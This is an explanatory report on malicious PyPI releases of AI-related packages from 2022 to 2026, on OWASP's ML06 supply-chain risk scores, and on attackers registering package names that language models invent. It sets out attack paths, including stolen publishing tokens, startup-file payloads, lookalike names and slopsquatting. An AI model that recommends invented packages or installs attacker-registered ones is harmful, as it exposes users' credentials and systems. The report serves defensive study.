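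On March 24, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) attributes both to a group called TeamPCP, which had also registered a web address resembling LiteLLM's to receive the stolen data. The uploads bypassed the build pipeline, and LiteLLM found no malicious code in its GitHub repository.

Accounts differ on when the malicious code ran. PyPI says it ran on installation. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 had the code in LiteLLM's server module, and version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads each time it starts. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) also describes this file.

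LiteLLM's account is more convincing because it names the files. PyPI may have used "install" loosely, since the first Python command after installing 1.82.8 was enough to run the code. The difference matters most to a team that installed 1.82.7 but never started the server, because the code may never have run on its machine. LiteLLM still advises such teams to replace every credential on the machine.

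Besides keys and passwords, the malware took cryptocurrency wallets and the user's command history, according to FutureSearch. It then encrypted the stolen data and sent it to the lookalike address. If it found credentials for a Kubernetes cluster, it also tried to install a backdoor on every machine in it.

A bug in the malware led to its discovery. A plugin for the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency on a machine at FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI research product. The startup file in version 1.82.8 launched another copy of Python to do the stealing. That copy read the same startup file and launched more copies, until the machine crashed. A FutureSearch engineer noticed and traced the cause with help from a coding agent.

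The first malicious release, 1.82.7, had no startup file, so it did not cause these crashes. FutureSearch did not add it to its warning until 12:30, almost two hours after the upload. If the attackers had released only 1.82.7, the attack might have lasted much longer.

The attackers also tried to disrupt the response. Hundreds of bots filled the GitHub discussion of the attack with junk comments, and someone used the owner's account to close the discussion as "not planned". Integrity360 reports that the junk comments began at 12:44.

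LiteLLM says the releases were live for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figure is almost certainly right, because PyPI received its first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and a quarantine within 40 minutes would have preceded that report.

The download count also supports the longer time. PyPI estimates that users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or 68,000 times in 40 minutes, but it counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious releases alone. A team that checked its logs only for the 40 minutes after the first upload would have missed most of the danger. LiteLLM's advice to check everything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 is safer.

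There were fewer victims than downloads because many downloads are automated. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because LiteLLM pins the packages in it. FutureSearch says it suffered minimal damage and lost no user data.

*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026), published in August, reports that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. PyPI's and LiteLLM's accounts don't say how many organisations were affected, so the first figure can't be checked against them. The pipeline figure is hard to reconcile with 119,000 downloads. It could be right if many pipelines got their copies from company mirrors, or if it includes every pipeline that used LiteLLM, whichever version it installed.

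A second attack in March hit `telnyx`, the client package for a phone and messaging service. PyPI traces it to the same compromise of Trivy. The malicious releases were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM's, even though PyPI's system quarantined them automatically. That system gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers. The first report arrived after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and the quarantine followed almost two hours later.

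### Four more packages in April and May

In April, attackers published malicious releases of Xinference, a tool for running models on a team's own servers. JFrog researcher Satou (2026) reports in *TeamPCP strikes again* that a user noticed unexplained searches for passwords and raised the matter on GitHub. The maintainers then yanked versions 2.6.0, 2.6.1 and 2.6.2. Unlike a deleted release, a yanked release can still be installed with pip if a project requires that exact version.

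The malicious code ran whenever a program imported Xinference, including when someone started the server. It searched for much the same credentials as the LiteLLM malware did, as well as VPN settings and the private keys that websites use for encryption. On Amazon's cloud, the code could list the names of stored secrets, but because of a mistake, its requests for their contents didn't specify which secret to retrieve.

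Satou attributes the attack to TeamPCP because the code contained the comment "hacked by teampcp" and its structure and targets resembled those of the LiteLLM malware. TeamPCP denied responsibility on Twitter and blamed a copycat.

Unlike the malware in the March attack, the Xinference malware did not encrypt what it stole and left no backdoor. Satou suggests that TeamPCP might have changed its methods or used an early version of its code. But thousands of people had downloaded the LiteLLM malware by then, so an imitator could easily have copied both the comment and the structure. A criminal group's denial is also weak evidence. How the attacker got permission to publish might be better evidence than anything in the code, but nobody has confirmed it.

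The next attack, on April 24, targeted `element-data`, a package that monitors machine learning systems for anomalies. According to Ars Technica's *Open source package with 1 million monthly downloads stole user credentials* (2026), attackers obtained the project's signing keys through a flaw in its workflow. They then published version 0.23.3 on PyPI and as a container image. When run, it searched for cloud keys, SSH keys and credentials for data warehouses, the large databases that companies use for analysis.

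The developers removed the release about 12 hours later, on a Saturday. At a million downloads a month, or about 1,400 an hour, the malicious release could have been downloaded up to about 17,000 times if traffic was steady and every user took the newest version. The real number was probably lower, since some users pin their versions.

On April 30, attackers published malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of PyTorch Lightning. On May 11, researchers at the security company Aikido discovered a much broader attack. LiteLLM reports that it affected more than 170 npm packages but only two on PyPI, including version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the client package of the AI company Mistral. This imbalance suggests that machine learning projects weren't the main target.

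The malicious code in `mistralai` ran when a program imported the package. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models, but it was not exposed because its developers use a general web package for those requests and never installed `mistralai`. A connector library that installed each service's own client package would have been exposed.

### LiteLLM's second compromise, October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM moved its releases to a new build pipeline with separate environments for different steps. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived ones. In October, an attacker used the new pipeline to publish a malicious release.

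The attack began with a leaked key. On May 27, LiteLLM published a settings file on GitHub that contained the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental system in which coding agents proposed changes to its code. The developers soon discovered the leak, replaced the file and decided to cancel the exposed keys, but they never cancelled the master key. According to Wang, the attacker used it on October 10, 136 days after the leak.

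The Agent Platform needed a GitHub token to propose changes. LiteLLM had given it a token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no special limits. The attacker stole the token and gained full control of every LiteLLM repository without having to pass two-factor authentication.

According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker ran jobs in two repositories late on October 10 to steal two engineers' GitHub tokens, then deleted the records of those jobs within minutes. The attacker also took tokens for several internal systems.

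The attacker first tried to get a change to the release system approved in the normal way, but failed because LiteLLM let very few people approve such changes. On October 21, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection. The release system then took its code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, whose name differs from the genuine `BerriAI/litellm` only by a hyphen.

Releases normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week to publish bug fixes faster, so the two engineers' tokens were enough. Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, and believes the attacker used the engineers' tokens to draw less attention.

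The pipeline published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC and the container images six minutes later. By 11:54, the attacker had deleted the records of the release jobs.

Singh found two malicious programs in the release. One stole credentials, including browser passwords, each time Python started. The other repeated the theft every hour and could download and run more code, so the attacker could keep using an infected machine after its owner changed the passwords. Neither program appeared in LiteLLM's public source code.

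Outsiders noticed this attack sooner than the one in March. Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it at 12:06, less than half an hour after publication. But LiteLLM's staff didn't learn of it until shortly before 13:00, or 6 a.m. in California. PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23.

Version 1.107.0 was available on PyPI for about 103 minutes, 77 of them after Machluf's report. In March, PyPI took 72 minutes from the first report to quarantine, so all of the improvement came from faster discovery. The infected container images remained available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

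Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the cloud security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The estimate is plausible. If users still installed LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, there would have been roughly 175,000 installs in 103 minutes, and 49,000 would be 28% of them. PyPI's estimate for March was 40% to 50%. The share may be lower because more teams pinned their versions after the first attack, but the normal number of installs may also have changed.

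This case has the clearest sign that someone used the stolen credentials. Wiz found that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals often run AI services on stolen accounts and leave the owners with the bill.

By October 26, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release. This is weak evidence that little happened, since companies may need weeks to investigate and may prefer not to publish their findings. LiteLLM did not identify the attacker. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group that investigators later linked to the March attack.

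### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

On November 17, someone published two malicious releases of Microsoft's official `agent-framework` package, a toolkit for building AI agents. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) reports that both releases came from the usual Microsoft-linked account on PyPI.

As of November 22, Microsoft had not explained how this happened, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). Read (2026) reports in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* that Microsoft's public repository had no matching release and no malicious code on its main branch. Microsoft also normally publishes a wheel, a source package and a matching version of the framework's core together, but version 1.26.1 was a wheel on its own. Read therefore thinks the attacker may have built the release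 elsewhere and uploaded it directly.

Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC. KBY Technologies reports that the package then went back to the clean 1.26.0 while the security company OX Security was still studying the malware. The attacker could still publish, however, and at 21:08 released 1.26.2 with the same malware in differently named files.

Both releases ran their malicious code whenever Python started, and applications kept working normally because they still used the genuine core. The code searched for passwords in settings files and in the environments of up to 300 other running programs. It also requested new access tokens from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which gives them to programs running on its machines so they don't need stored passwords. KBY Technologies cites a JFrog finding that one of the token requests was malformed, so at least that request would have failed. StepSecurity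 had not confirmed that the attacker obtained any new tokens.

Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports a total exposure of about 45 minutes and about 190,000 monthly downloads. At a steady rate, that is about 200 downloads in 45 minutes. Some of those users would have pinned an older version.

The attacker also chose a poor destination for the stolen data, a free web service that accepts at most 100 requests per address. Read found that the service had recorded no more than 50. The number of victims whose data reached the attacker could be even lower, because the code ran each time Python started and one machine could send several requests. However, a single request from a build server might contain enough credentials to compromise a whole company.

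In a similar theft earlier that year, an attacker had stolen the PyPI token for `durabletask`, another of Microsoft's Python packages, and used it to publish malware. StepSecurity (2026) reports that a May 19 attack on PyPI, apparently the same one, used a contributor's credentials. The same contributor's account was involved in an attack on Microsoft's GitHub code in June. One of the malicious files in the June attack would run a password stealer as soon as a developer opened the project folder in the editor VS Code. Read found no link between the `durabletask` attack and the one on `agent-framework`.

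### How one theft leads to another

The table lists the eight cases with the fullest accounts.

| Package | Date | Way in | When the code ran | Time on PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `torchtriton` (PyTorch nightly) | December 2022 | Same name as a real dependency | On import | About 5 days |
| Ultralytics | December 2024 | Build pipeline, then an uncancelled token | On use | About 12 hours for the first release |
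| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 2026 | Credentials stolen through Trivy | When the server module loaded; from 1.82.8, at every Python start | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx | March 2026 | Credentials stolen through Trivy | On installation (PyPI) or import (Satou) | 3 h 42 min |
| Xinference | April 2026 | Unconfirmed | On import | Not stated |
| `element-data` | April 2026 | Flaw in the project's workflow | When someone ran it | About 12 hours |
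| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | October 2026 | Leaked key, then stolen GitHub tokens | At every Python start | 1 h 43 min |
| `agent-framework` | November 2026 | Unconfirmed | At every Python start | About 45 min |

In four of the eight cases, the attacker used a stolen or leaked credential to publish at least one of the malicious releases. The compromise of Trivy led to the compromises of LiteLLM and Telnyx. In October, the leaked master key gave access to the owner's more useful token, which then gave access to the engineers' still more useful tokens. Most of the malware in the table also looked for credentials, which attackers could have used to compromise more packages.

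The evidence doesn't show that all the attacks belonged to one campaign. Nobody has confirmed how attackers compromised Xinference or `agent-framework`, and LiteLLM's October attack started with its own leaked key, with no known link to the thefts in March. The `torchtriton` attack required no stolen credential.

These are also only the attacks that somebody discovered, and many were easy to notice. One crashed a machine, another searched for passwords where a user could see it, and the miner in Ultralytics used up processing power. The exposure times in the table may therefore be much shorter than those of malicious releases in general. The code hidden in event-stream, which stole only from users of one wallet app, lasted two and a half months.

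A hypothetical example shows how many quiet attacks the public record could miss. Suppose attackers plant 20 malicious releases in a year. Ten are conspicuous and are found within hours. The other ten are quiet, and each has a 10% chance of being found by the end of the year. On average, the public record would then contain 11 attacks, ten of which lasted only hours, while nine others would still be running. The real number of quiet attacks could be zero or much larger than in this example, and we can't tell which from a list of discovered attacks.

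## How does OWASP rate this weakness?

OWASP rates reliance on untrusted third-party code as easy to exploit and easy to detect. Calling it "easy to exploit but hard to detect" gets the second rating wrong, though "hard to detect" resembles a warning in OWASP's example that the victim may not realise for a long time that a package is malicious. The rating and the warning can both be right, because "detectability" can mean how easy it is to find the weakness in a system or how likely the defender is to notice someone exploiting it.

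### What the entry contains

OWASP's machine learning list covers this weakness in entry ML06:2023, which OWASP has renamed at least twice. In August 2023 the entry's title was "Corrupted Packages", according to Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023). The title is "AI Supply Chain Attacks" in draft v0.3 and "ML Supply Chain Attacks" in a later version. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, also uses the later title in its summary, *OWASP ML Security Top 10*.

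The table compares the scores in OWASP's draft v0.3 with those in a Japanese translation of the later version, *ML06:2023 ML サプライチェーン攻撃 (ML Supply Chain Attacks)*.

| Factor | Draft v0.3 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 5 (Easy) | 4 (Easy) |
| ML Application Specific | 5 | 5 |
| ML Operations Specific | 3 | 3 |
| Detectability | 5 (Easy) | 5 (Easy) |
| Technical impact | 4 (Moderate) | 5 (Moderate) |

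Neither version rates detectability "Difficult", so "hard to detect" does not come from the score in either one. The rating may have been different in the "Corrupted Packages" draft, but Security Boulevard's summary of that draft leaves out the scores. The Japanese heading for detectability literally means "degree of difficulty of detection", so a reader who saw the 5 without the word "easy" could take it to mean very difficult.

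In its example of a modified NumPy package, OWASP warns that the attack could go unnoticed, a few lines after scoring its detectability "Easy". The score applies to this particular attack, because OWASP says in draft v0.3 that the sample chart is based only on the scenario. Both versions say that the chart is only a sample and that the real risk depends on the system.

A summary may include only the warning. SecPod's *OWASP's Top 10 Vulnerabilities in ML Security* (2024), for example, repeats it almost word for word and omits the scores, so its readers would reasonably conclude that OWASP considers the weakness hard to detect.

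In the later version, OWASP added two scenarios to the one about packages. In the first, a company leaves a model-serving platform open to the internet without a login. In the second, an attacker impersonates an organisation on a model hub and uploads a malicious model. Anyone who scans the internet can find the open platform, but an employee who downloads the malicious model may see nothing wrong. The entry still has one set of scores for all three scenarios.

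The exact numbers don't mean much either. OWASP doesn't define the scale, which seems to run from 1 to 5, and the labels don't always go with the same numbers. An exploitability of 4 is "Easy" in the later version of this entry, but "Moderate" in draft v0.3's entry on model theft. Technical impact rose from 4 to 5 between the two versions, but its label stayed "Moderate". OWASP gives no reason for either change, so the changes don't show that the attack became harder or more damaging.

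The two "specific" scores are even less clear. In its entry on transfer learning (adapting an existing model to a new task), OWASP explains an application score of 4 by saying that the attack targets the machine learning application. In the entry on model skewing, which concerns manipulated training data, it explains the same score by saying that the attacker understands the project, which describes the attacker rather than the target. OWASP still labels the whole list a draft and says that it changes frequently, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

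### Finding the weakness or noticing the attack

The layout of the ML06 table closely resembles that of OWASP's 2017 list of web application risks, where detectability means how easy a weakness is to find. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Details About Risk Factors* (2017) puts detectability under "Security Weakness" and gives "Easy" the highest score, 3. A higher score means a higher risk, because attackers can also find the weakness more easily. The 2017 method does not account for the possibility that the defender finds and fixes it first.

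A reader who takes detectability to mean how easily a team can notice an attack will misread "Detectability: Easy" as reassuring and a high score as a reason to worry less.

OWASP's own contributors have mixed up these meanings. In *Risk factors in all categories need rewrite*, a GitHub user called planetlevel complained about a draft of OWASP's list for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Most of the draft's detectability descriptions were about spotting attacks, for instance through logging, when they should have been about finding vulnerabilities. The proposed correction links to the 2017 method, whose scores run from 1 to 3, but lists options scored 1, 3, 7 and 9, which come from a different OWASP method.

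The machine learning list contains the same mixture. OWASP explains some of the detectability scores in draft v0.3, and the explanations are about noticing an attack:

- **Manipulated inputs, 3 (Moderate).** People may not be able to see that an attacker has altered an image.
- **Transfer learning attacks, 1 (Difficult).** The compromised model's results may look correct.
- **Model skewing, 2 (Difficult).** The team may not notice the skew during testing.

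ML06 has no such explanation. If its score of 5 also measured how easy the attack is to notice, it would contradict the scenario beside it and be hard to reconcile with the 1 for transfer learning attacks. A package that quietly alters a model's answers, like the ones Gao and colleagues sketched, can leave a team with results as plausible as those from a model that was compromised before the team downloaded it.

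The 5 makes sense with the 2017 meaning. Anyone who can read the email project's `requirements.txt` can see that it relies on PyTorch and Transformers. An attacker without access to the file could guess PyTorch and would usually be right. OWASP most likely used the 2017 meaning for ML06 and the other meaning for several neighbouring entries. But the 5 could also be a simple mistake, and OWASP doesn't say which it was.

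Even the 2017 meaning is open to some argument, because OWASP's wording is "untrusted third-party code" and not just "third-party code". Seeing that a project uses outside packages takes seconds, but establishing whether the team has good reasons to trust them takes much longer, so a score of 5 suits the first task much better.

Security Boulevard repeats this ambiguity. It describes membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a person's record was in the training data, as moderately challenging "to both exploit and detect". That matches the "Moderate" scores in draft v0.3, but a reader can't tell whether "detect" means finding the flaw or catching the attacker.

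### Why the scores don't produce a risk rating

The 2017 method combines four scores into one number. As OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Note About Risks* (2017) explains, the average of exploitability, prevalence (how common the weakness is) and detectability gives the likelihood, which OWASP then multiplies by the technical impact:

Risk = (exploitability + prevalence + detectability) ÷ 3 × impact

The closest entry in OWASP's 2017 list covers vulnerable components. OWASP rates it 2 for exploitability, 3 for prevalence, 2 for detectability and 2 for impact. The risk is therefore (2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 3 × 2, or about 4.7, which puts it ninth out of ten. The risk would rise to 5.3 if such components were easier to find (a detectability of 3) and fall to 4.0 if they were hard to find (a detectability of 1).

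This formula can't produce a rating for ML06 because the entry has no prevalence score. In 2017, OWASP calculated prevalence from statistics that several organisations supplied, but the ML06 entry has no comparable statistics.

If prevalence also runs from 1 to 5, the formula still gives only a range, from 14.7 to 20 out of a possible 25 with the draft v0.3 scores and from 16.7 to 23.3 with the later ones. Neither range is comparable with the 4.7 for vulnerable components, because the 2017 scores only go up to 3.

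If a team lowers the detectability score from 5 to 1 to reflect how stealthy the attack is, the draft v0.3 result falls to between 9.3 and 14.7. The weakness would then look safer because the attack is hard to notice.

The impact score isn't reliable either. In the entries for manipulated inputs, transfer learning and model skewing, OWASP gives a technical score of 5 (Difficult) in the impact column because the attack takes a lot of technical knowledge, so the score measures difficulty rather than damage. ML06's technical score of 4 has no explanation and could measure either. If it measures difficulty, multiplying by it would make a harder attack look more dangerous.

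### A full rating of the email project

OWASP also has a longer method, the *Risk Rating Methodology*, that scores the two kinds of detection separately. It uses eight factors for likelihood, each scored from 0 or 1 up to 9. "Ease of discovery" measures how easily attackers can find the weakness, and "intrusion detection" measures how likely the defender is to notice an attack. An attack that is likely to be noticed gets a low score for intrusion detection, because detection lowers the risk.

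The table rates the email project, with a small company as its owner.

| Factor | Score | OWASP's option | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill level | 6 | Network and programming skills | Ordinary programming is enough to write and upload a malicious package |
| Motive | 9 | High reward | The machine holds a key to the company's cloud storage |
| Opportunity | 7 | Some access or resources required | A lookalike package needs only an account, but a bad release of a known package usually needs a stolen credential |
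| Size | 9 | Anonymous internet users | Almost anyone can open a PyPI account |
| Ease of discovery | 7 | Easy | An attacker can guess the main packages |
| Ease of exploit | 5 | Easy | Installed code gets the training script's access without any further flaw |
| Awareness | 9 | Public knowledge | OWASP and many others have published the weakness |
| Intrusion detection | 8 | Logged without review | The machine keeps logs, but nobody reads them |

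The scores add up to 60, so the average is 7.5. OWASP counts anything from 6 to 9 as high.

Several of these choices are debatable. OWASP recommends assuming the worst-case attacker, which would justify a 9 for skill and raise the average to 7.875. But an attacker who has to take over a well-known package needs special access and faces a difficult job. That would lower opportunity to 4 and ease of exploit to 3, for an average of 6.875, which is still a high likelihood.

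The skill score rises with the attacker's ability, which can look backwards because attacks that require less skill are easier to carry out. Contributors to OWASP's old wiki had an edit war over this. One of them pointed out that the factor describes the expected attackers, not the skill the attack requires, and that more skilled attackers are more dangerous.

OWASP averages another four factors to get the technical impact:

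- **Loss of confidentiality, 7.** A malicious package could take all the customer emails and the cloud key, which fits "extensive critical data disclosed". If the key opened everything the company owns, the score would be 9.
- **Loss of integrity, 7.** The package could relabel the training data or replace the weights, so "extensive seriously corrupt data" fits.
- **Loss of availability, 5.** The company might have to stop sorting complaints automatically while it rebuilds the machine. That is a serious interruption to a secondary service.
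- **Loss of accountability, 7.** PyPI has a record of the account that uploaded the package, but the account may be stolen. OWASP's option for this is "possibly traceable".

The average is 6.5, which is also high. In OWASP's table of severities, a high likelihood and a high impact make a critical risk.

This result depends heavily on the availability score. If staff could easily sort the emails by hand for a week, availability might score 1 instead of 5. The impact would then fall to 5.5, which is medium, and the risk would fall from critical to high.

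OWASP says a team with good information about the business impact should use that instead of the technical impact. If the company expects a minor effect on profit (3), a loss of goodwill (5), a clear breach of data rules (5) and the exposure of thousands of people's details (7), the average is 5, so the impact is medium and the overall risk is high. A student with a public dataset might score 1, 1, 2 and 3, for an average of 1.75, and the overall risk would be medium at the same likelihood.

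### What averaging hides

If the company replaced its unread logs with active detection, the intrusion detection score would drop from 8 to 1, nearly the factor's full range. The average likelihood score would drop only from 7.5 to 6.625, so the likelihood would still be high and the risk still critical.

The next table shows the average for each combination of the two kinds of detection, with the other six scores unchanged.

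| | Attack logged without review (8) | Active detection (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness easy to find (7) | 7.5 | 6.625 |
| Weakness difficult to find (3) | 7.0 | 6.125 |

All four results are high. For this project, whether the weakness is "easy" or "hard" to detect, in either sense, doesn't affect OWASP's final rating, because the scores for the attackers, ease of exploit and public awareness are high enough to outweigh both factors.

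This happens because each of the eight factors counts for only an eighth of the average. Even the largest possible change in intrusion detection, from 9 to 1, moves the result by one point. But monitoring that stops an attack in time can remove most of the danger. If a malicious release has a 10% chance of reaching the company in a given year, and monitoring blocks nine out of ten such releases before they do any harm, the chance of harm falls from 10% to 1%, while OWASP's score falls by only about 12%.

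An attack also needs several conditions to be met at once, which an average doesn't reflect. If ease of exploit were 1, OWASP's score for a theoretical attack, the likelihood would still be 7.0. If the attack also required full access or expensive resources, which OWASP scores as 0 for opportunity, the likelihood would be 6.125. The other six scores are enough to keep the likelihood high, even though a theoretical attack that requires full access should not be rated that way.

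OWASP counts intrusion detection only towards likelihood, which is also odd, because quick detection often limits the damage rather than preventing the attack. For example, a company that noticed the theft of its cloud key within an hour might be able to cancel the key before the thief did much with it, but OWASP's impact score would stay the same.

OWASP allows teams to give some factors more weight. If the company counts intrusion detection three times, the likelihood is 7.6 with unread logs and 5.5 with active detection. Active detection then lowers the likelihood to medium and the risk to high, which seems closer to the truth. But the method provides no basis for choosing three. OWASP suggests adjusting the model until its ratings match those of a team of experts, in which case the ratings depend mostly on the experts' judgment.

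OWASP acknowledges these limits. It begins with a disclaimer that people have argued about the methodology for years, particularly about the attacker's skill level. It refers readers to methods it calls "more mature, popular, or well established", including ones from the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian government. It also warns that the estimates are quite uncertain. In OWASP's worked example, seven of the 16 scores aren't among the options it lists. For example, motive is scored 2, but the choices are 1, 4 and 9.

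The 2017 method also leaves out the likelihood that anyone will attack and the effect on the business, which OWASP left each organisation to judge. The critical rating for the email project is about as reliable as the assumptions behind it, but the longer method at least requires a team to write them down, so a colleague who disagrees with the 5 for availability can say so.

### Supply chains in the 2025 list

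OWASP's newer list for web applications relies more on data, though very little of that data covers supply chains. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks "Software Supply Chain Failures" third. The category replaces "Vulnerable and Outdated Components", which ranked sixth in 2021, and also covers compromises of packages, build systems and software distribution services. Several security companies and other organisations contributed test results from more than 2.8 million applications. Supply-chain failures had the fewest occurrences of any category but the highest average scores for exploitability and impact.

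Those averages are weak evidence for ML06's "Easy" exploitability rating because they come from so few entries. OWASP calculated them from entries in the CVE catalogue of known flaws, using CVSS, a standard system for scoring such flaws. *OWASP 2025 Top 10 Adds Software Supply Chain Failures* (Gooding, 2025) reports that the category had only 11 of the nearly 220,000 CVE entries OWASP had extracted when it published its release candidate in November 2025. With 11 entries, a single flaw that scores 10 instead of 5 raises the average by almost half a point.

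Impact scores also depend on the version of CVSS, and OWASP found that they average almost a point and a half higher in version 3 than in version 2. OWASP weights its averages by how many entries have scores from each version, but a category made up mostly of recent flaws could still get a higher impact score partly because more of its entries use version 3. OWASP doesn't say how old the 11 entries are.

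CVE entries also mostly describe accidental flaws rather than malicious packages, so an average over them is weak evidence of how easy it is to get a malicious release into PyPI and onto someone's machine.

The problem may be common despite the small number of occurrences. Gooding reports that the category had the highest average incidence rate, at 5.19% of tested applications, compared with 3.73% for broken access control, which is first on the list. A category can have the highest rate and the fewest occurrences if testers check few applications for it. For example, 5.19% of 10,000 applications is 519, while 3.73% of a million is 37,300. OWASP hasn't said that this explains the figures, but it believes the category is scarce in the data because it is hard to test for.

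Practitioners' opinions probably explain much of the high ranking. OWASP chose eight of the ten categories from the data and the other two from a survey of people who work in application security, since test results can lag years behind new threats. Half of those surveyed ranked supply-chain failures as their top concern, according to Gooding. The survey is useful evidence of what worries practitioners, but it doesn't measure how often these failures occur. Supply chain is also third in OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models (*LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*).

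OWASP's remark about testing seems to contradict ML06's detectability score of 5, even if detectability means how easy the weakness is to find, as it did in 2017. That year, OWASP gave vulnerable components a middle score of 2 out of 3. The three judgements probably differ because they concern different things. A scanner can quickly check a project's packages for known flaws, but a tester who examines the email project can't see whether the progress bar's maintainers have left a valid publishing token on a stolen laptop.

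## Is the attack easy to carry out and hard to detect?

Anyone can publish a malicious package within minutes, but getting it onto many machines usually takes a stolen credential or a flaw in someone's build pipeline. How hard the attack is to detect depends on who is looking. Registries and security companies catch many malicious packages soon after release, and an auditor can find the weakness before any attack happens. The description "easy to exploit but hard to detect" best fits the position of the team that installs the package, which often doesn't notice the attack in time.

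### Publishing under a new name

An attacker who publishes a package under a new name needs little more than a PyPI account and a few lines of code. `Collored`, a package described in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, used 26 lines of code to download and run a trojan in an early version and 17 in a later one. Another package's code closely resembled code that Metasploit, a security testing toolkit, generates automatically.

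The attack is also easy to repeat. The security company Veracode describes an attacker who, in just over an hour, published 451 packages aimed at users of popular Python libraries including PyTorch. According to *CHASE* (2026), a mass upload of lookalike packages in March 2024 forced PyPI to suspend new uploads temporarily. OffSeq's *nebulallm (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026) describes a more recent package, from October 2026, whose name suggests a language-model tool. Its installation script fetches a second script, which fetches a malicious Windows library.

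*Backstabber's Knife Collection* describes 174 malicious packages from 2015 to 2019, of which 61% imitated the name of an existing package. Half of these imitations differed from the original by no more than one character. Attackers dropped letters, moved hyphens, or wrote "colour" where the real package had "color". PyPI now checks for close imitations, but attackers don't rely only on typing errors. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a catalogue of 1,232 attacks that confused victims about names in 13 ways.

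Getting people to install the package is much harder than publishing it. The PyPI study checked download records for 861 malicious packages and found that only 39% had more than 100 downloads before discovery, and some of those downloads were probably automated. However, `request`, one letter short of the popular `requests`, had more than six million. Most lookalikes reach few people, but attackers can publish hundreds because each takes almost no effort.

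### Names that language models invent

Attackers can also get package names from language models, which sometimes recommend packages that don't exist when they write code. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for someone to follow the recommendation. Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

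The best-known measurements come from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*. They gave 16 models programming questions in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Some questions came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of real packages. The researchers took package names from install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original question. They counted a name as invented if it wasn't in the registry's list.

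On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names in total.

An attacker needs package names that a model invents repeatedly. In *Package Hallucinations* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues report that about 45% of the invented names reappeared every time they repeated the question, and about 60% reappeared at least once in ten tries. They also warn against relying on a check that the package exists, because the check will pass once an attacker has registered the name.

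*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In November, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries with two methods each, in two rounds on different days. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of each model's package mentions were invented.

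That rate is about the same as that of the commercial models of 2024, though the comparison isn't exact. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements rather than asking the models for lists. A package's import name may differ from its name on PyPI, so earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct imports as invented packages. Correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

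All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov estimates that an attacker could run a similar search for about $1,160. However, PyPI's rules let outsiders register only 41 of the Python names on an earlier version of the shared list, well under half.

So far, few people seem to be registering these names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers away. The list of shared names was accidentally public for six months without any visible increase in registrations, but the test was so small that it could have detected only a large increase.

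The models still recommended at least 23 package names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

Small models that people run on their own computers make up package names more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages. One model made up 35.6% of its Python package names, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model made up 49.0% of its Ruby package names. Larger models in the same family had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower.

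These studies mostly measure models answering from memory. A coding agent that looks up packages should invent fewer package names, but it may still choose one that an attacker has already registered.

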